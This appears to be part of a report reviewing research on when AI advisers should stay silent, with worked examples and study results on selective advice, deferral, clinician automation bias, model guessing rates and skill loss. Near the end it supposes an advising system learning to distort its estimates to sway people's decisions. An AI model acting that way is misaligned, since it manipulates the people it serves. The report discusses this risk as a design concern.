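Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, derive the best rule. Let r₀(x) be the chance that a person gets case x wrong without advice, and r₁(x) the chance that she gets it wrong with advice. Then

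value of advice on case x = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

The AI should advise whenever this value is positive. If it may advise on only 30% of cases, it should choose those with the highest values and still skip any with a negative value. The AI's accuracy does not appear in the formula and matters only through its effect on the person's answers.

Nobody can observe the same person's error rates on the same case both with and without advice, because she either sees the advice or doesn't. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use records in which different people judged the same cases with and without advice. They train one model to predict errors without advice and another to predict errors with it, then take the difference between the two predictions.

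### Why the AI's confidence is not enough

A simpler rule would use only the AI's confidence. Suppose people who check emails for fraud miss 40% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly reject 10% of the genuine ones. With the AI's advice, they make 20% errors of each kind. Now take two emails on which the AI is equally confident:

| | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud, according to the AI | 30% | 70% |
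| AI's confidence in its answer | 70% | 70% |
| People's error rate without advice | 19% | 31% |
| People's error rate with advice | 20% | 20% |

For email A, the error rate without advice is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%, so the advice slightly raises the error rate. For email B, the advice prevents a third of the errors. A rule based on confidence would treat the two emails the same way.

Giacchetta and colleagues found a similar problem in recorded decisions about 1,000 real emails. On the 200 emails set aside for testing, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Showing advice on the emails where the model was least certain never made people more accurate than showing none. Showing it where its estimated value was highest raised accuracy to about 81%, which is only about four more correct decisions than with no advice. In a second task, identifying objects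 in noisy images, advice on every case raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and choosing which cases got advice added at most about one more point.

A selective policy can do worse than never advising, because the estimated values can be wrong. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. For example, if the estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI advises on a quarter of cases, accuracy can fall at most 5 points below what people achieve alone.

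People also find it hard to judge from a displayed confidence score when to rely on an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a rational person who trusts an AI more when its calibrated confidence is higher may still never reach the best decisions. The task is easier if the chance of disease, for example, always rises with both her confidence and the AI's confidence that the patient has it. She then needs to learn only one cut-off for the AI's score at each level of her own confidence. If she distinguishes five levels and the AI reports 20, that means five cut-offs. Without that consistent relationship, she might have to learn the right decision for each of the 100 combinations.

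### The same 100 cases under five arrangements

In an invented example, an AI is confident on 60 of 100 cases and unsure on the other 40. When it is confident, the AI is right 95% of the time, the person alone 75%, and the person with its advice 85%. When it is unsure, the AI is right 60% of the time, the person alone 70%, and the person with its advice 62%.

| Arrangement | Right on the 60 | Right on the 40 | Total |
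|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never advises | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| The AI always advises | 51 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| The AI advises only when confident | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| The AI decides everything | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| The AI decides the 60, the person the 40 | 57 | 28 | 85 |

In an ordinary trial, constant advice would look like a success, because the person scores 2.8 points higher with it than alone. But on the 40 unsure cases, the person gets 3.2 fewer answers right with constant advice than alone, a loss that selective advice avoids.

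Holding back help still leaves the team two points behind the AI. On the 60 confident cases, the person gets 51 right with advice, and the AI would get 57 right alone. Silence cannot recover those six answers, because the person would have to let the AI decide, as she does in the last row of the table.

These totals assume that the software sorts the cases perfectly. If it misplaces a share e of each kind of case, the selective total falls to 79 − 9.2e. Selective advice then beats constant advice only if the software misplaces fewer than about 35% of cases.

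The arrangement in the last row is deferral. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version for photographs taken by automatic wildlife cameras. Most of these photographs contain no animal. A model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1. The system finds the range of scores in which people have been more accurate than the model, sends photographs in that range to a person, and decides the rest itself. On past data, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, while choosing perfectly between their answers would have been right 99.4% of the time. The researchers chose to send people only 1% of the photographs.

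Deferral can therefore save much labour, while selective advice saves only the time people would have spent considering the advice. But deferral needs permission to automate and a reliable signal for sorting the cases. The AI's prediction provided that signal for chest X-rays, but confidence scores mostly failed to do so on the AI-checking tasks.

The same choice can apply to an AI as a whole. Kong and colleagues derived thresholds which imply that, if a person ignores the overlap, a weak AI's advice should be withheld and a strong enough AI should decide alone. If an AI improves quickly, withholding its advice may help only briefly.

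### Software that learns when to advise

Noti and Chen tested selective advice on people. To train their advising program, they used 6,250 earlier estimates of defendants' risk and recorded whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. Then 1,096 online workers each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. They could revise an estimate when they saw the algorithm's, except in the group that received no advice.

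The main score was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise.

| Advice | Score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program chose | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |

The program gave advice on 37% of the estimates. It beat constant advice by 0.011, about a fifth of what constant advice had added to people's own score. The random group did worse than the group that always had advice, so giving less advice was not enough by itself. The last row shows what perfect timing could add, but that would require knowing the outcome in advance.

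People who received selective advice still scored lower than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They beat it on a second score, 1 minus the size of the error, but that score rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect a higher score by answering 0% than by answering 30%.

Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that worries mainly about missed offenders might prefer constant advice.

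Noti and Chen also found signs that constant advice makes people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero. Unaided people gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. People who always saw advice almost stopped estimating zero, while people who received selective advice estimated zero 11.0% of the time. Constant advice may therefore remove some of the independent judgement that makes a second opinion useful.

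Wolczynski and colleagues design the adviser for a particular person. When an AI contradicts her on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the chance that it is the AI, a the chance that she accepts the advice, and c the cost of her time, measured in right answers. A simplified version of their calculation is

value of contradicting her = a × (2q − 1) − c

In the earlier example of the doctor, q is 0.7. If c is 0.1, contradicting her is worth 0.1 right answers per case when she accepts half of the advice, but −0.06 when she accepts a tenth of it. The adviser should then stay silent, even though it is probably right. Wolczynski and colleagues use a person's confidence and the confidence the AI displays to estimate how likely the person is to accept advice. They tested the method on real data but simulated how experts would respond to the advice, so it still needs a trial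 with real experts.

Advice can also affect how a person responds to later advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a driver who parks in her own garage every day and learns to ignore the car's collision warnings. In the paper's model, a user's engagement θ is the chance that the user follows the next piece of advice. Unneeded advice multiplies θ by 1 − η, where η sets how fast engagement changes, and advice that corrects a mistake raises θ by η(1 − θ). With η at 0.3, three unneeded warnings reduce θ from 1 to 0.34, and one useful correction then raises it to only 0.54.

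The assistant cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from the user's results and plans several decisions ahead. In a simulated run of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In further simulations with the same main settings, the figures were 87%, 84% and 65% respectively, a smaller gain for planned advice over constant advice.

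Those settings favour withholding advice, because the user is always right on familiar tasks and doesn't need help with them. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered the user's accuracy on familiar tasks to 80%, the best plan was to advise every time. The model also assumes that the AI is never wrong, and the study involved no real users.

### How people respond to silence

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an October 2026 experiment on whether people stay willing to take an AI's advice if it sometimes gives none. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and never learned whether they were right. One group received advice every time. In the other, the AI gave no advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random. The AI's advice was always sound, so any difference between the groups came from how people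 responded to the missing advice and to being told that the AI advised selectively.

The researchers analysed 455 people and measured how often they switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financial experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

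The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among participants who did not rate themselves as experts could easily be due to chance. Weighted by group size, the two changes cancel out almost exactly, so the average alone would have shown no effect.

Sometimes withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among experts whose assistant was sometimes silent, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, which the researchers consider part of the explanation. But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of it remains unexplained.

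The comparison has another weakness. On decisions where one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation for a particular good option, even if the participant had already picked a different good one. The self-rated experts may have tired of this unnecessary disagreement. The researchers found no support for this, but with only 115 self-rated experts they could have missed it. The experiment also lasted about 15 minutes. Finally, accepting more of the AI's advice would be harmful if that advice were bad.

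Withholding an AI's prediction can also change the decision at hand. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI scored the likelihood of three possible causes, which can occur together: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some clinicians, the software replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model deferred to them.

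When the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without an AI and 50% of the time when they saw its score. Hiding the score restored only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw a message in place of the score were also more likely than those without an AI to leave a patient's condition untreated. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

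This result is a warning for real systems because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, whereas hospital software would have to guess which scores were wrong. However, the clinicians always did the cases without an AI first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the difference.

Bondi and colleagues found the opposite effect with the wildlife photographs. On difficult images, people were right 61.9% of the time when a message said the AI had deferred, and 58.4% without it. The message may have prompted them to look harder. A designer therefore cannot assume that people will perform as they would have with no AI. In the invented example, selective advice beats constant advice only if the person's accuracy on the 40 silent cases stays above 62%.

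### Whether current assistants know their limits

An assistant can at least stay silent when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess in this situation. It takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The differences in autumn 2026 were large:

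| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and decline the rest, while Gemini 4 Argon would give one or two wrong answers. Leading companies can evidently build models that usually decline when they lack an answer, but users cannot assume that a powerful model will do so.

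A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. In the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which penalises wrong answers.

Guessing rates also leave out the user, but whether an assistant should advise depends on the user's accuracy as well as its own. A model with a 60% chance of being right could help a novice who would be right 30% of the time and mislead an expert who would be right 90% of the time.

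### Who decides when help appears

Withholding advice can be paternalistic. A doctor may reasonably object if software hides information about her patient because it predicts she will misuse it. The software could let her request the advice.

In two experiments with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared letting people choose which cases to get advice on with having software choose for them. Either way, people could get advice on at most 6 or 14 of 20 cases. With noisy images, they were right 80% of the time when the software chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. With emails, the scores were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference.

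People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they asked for it, but only 85% when it appeared automatically. Those who asked may have been the ones who felt they needed help, so this doesn't prove that asking makes people more receptive. Even well-timed advice helps only if people follow it, and accuracy on the emails would have been 85% if everyone had followed the advice the software chose to show.

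Another option is to let people switch the AI off. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could mute an AI teammate before a question was read. Teams muted it more on subjects where it was weak, such as music. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving it on throughout. The ninth, a strong team, muted it too often. Like the workers Cachon has in mind, the players only had to learn which kinds of question the AI handled well, rather than judge individual answers.

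Software that decides for people whether to offer help may also have too little information about them. The policy tested by Giacchetta and colleagues predicts errors for an average person, and a personal adviser of the kind Wolczynski and colleagues propose needs a record of the user's past decisions, which a new employee does not have. It would be easier to give people a short questionnaire about their expertise. But in the experiment on financial decisions, people's response to silence depended on how expert they felt, and their actual accuracy did not predict it. A questionnaire might therefore predict how someone will react to silence without showing whether they need advice.

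Responsibility is harder to settle. Suppose the AI flags a disease, the software hides the flag, and the clinician misses the disease. She made the decision, but under a rule someone else chose for what she could see. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, about 11% of the hidden scores were correct, a share the researchers set because real software would also hide some good advice. An organisation that relies on software to catch the AI's mistakes, as Noti and Chen propose, should accept responsibility for the rule, record the advice it hides, and have someone review a sample.

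Always showing advice is also a choice, and it can do harm that selective advice would prevent. The stronger concern is software that learns to influence people. Noti and Chen trained their advising program separately from the risk algorithm so that the algorithm would not learn to distort its estimates to change people's minds. Wolczynski and colleagues train the advice and its timing together and reward advice that people are likely to accept. Their system shows users how confident it is, but an organisation should check that this confidence matches how often the advice is right.

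### When people lose practice

Selective advice works only if the person does well enough on the cases where the AI gives none. If always getting help on the other cases weakens her skills, her unaided accuracy in the invented example could fall from 70% to below 62%, and advising her on every case would then give better results.

The best-known evidence for such a decline is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. After Polish doctors began using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that each doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They had the AI on some days and not on others, and the decline appeared within three months.

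The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it cannot separate a loss of skill from other changes between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the AI. The paper raises the possibility that exposure to AI could make doctors less motivated and less focused without it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

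A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about learning. Researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was particularly large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial shows that people learned less from one task, but not that they lost a skill they already had.

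The kind of help may matter as much as the amount. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) studied two groups, of 139 and 111 people, who solved game-like problems with an AI and later without it. People did better alone if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them the next move. Weaker players may have asked for the next move more often, so the link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that an assistant could explain the situation and leave the decision to the person, instead of giving full advice or staying silent.

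Selective advice gives people some practice, but mostly on the cases where the AI is least useful. An organisation that wants people to stay skilled at the other cases would also have to withhold advice on a few where it helps, as it would for permanent monitoring. In the invented example, doing this on three of the 60 confident cases would reduce the number of right answers by about 0.3 per hundred cases.
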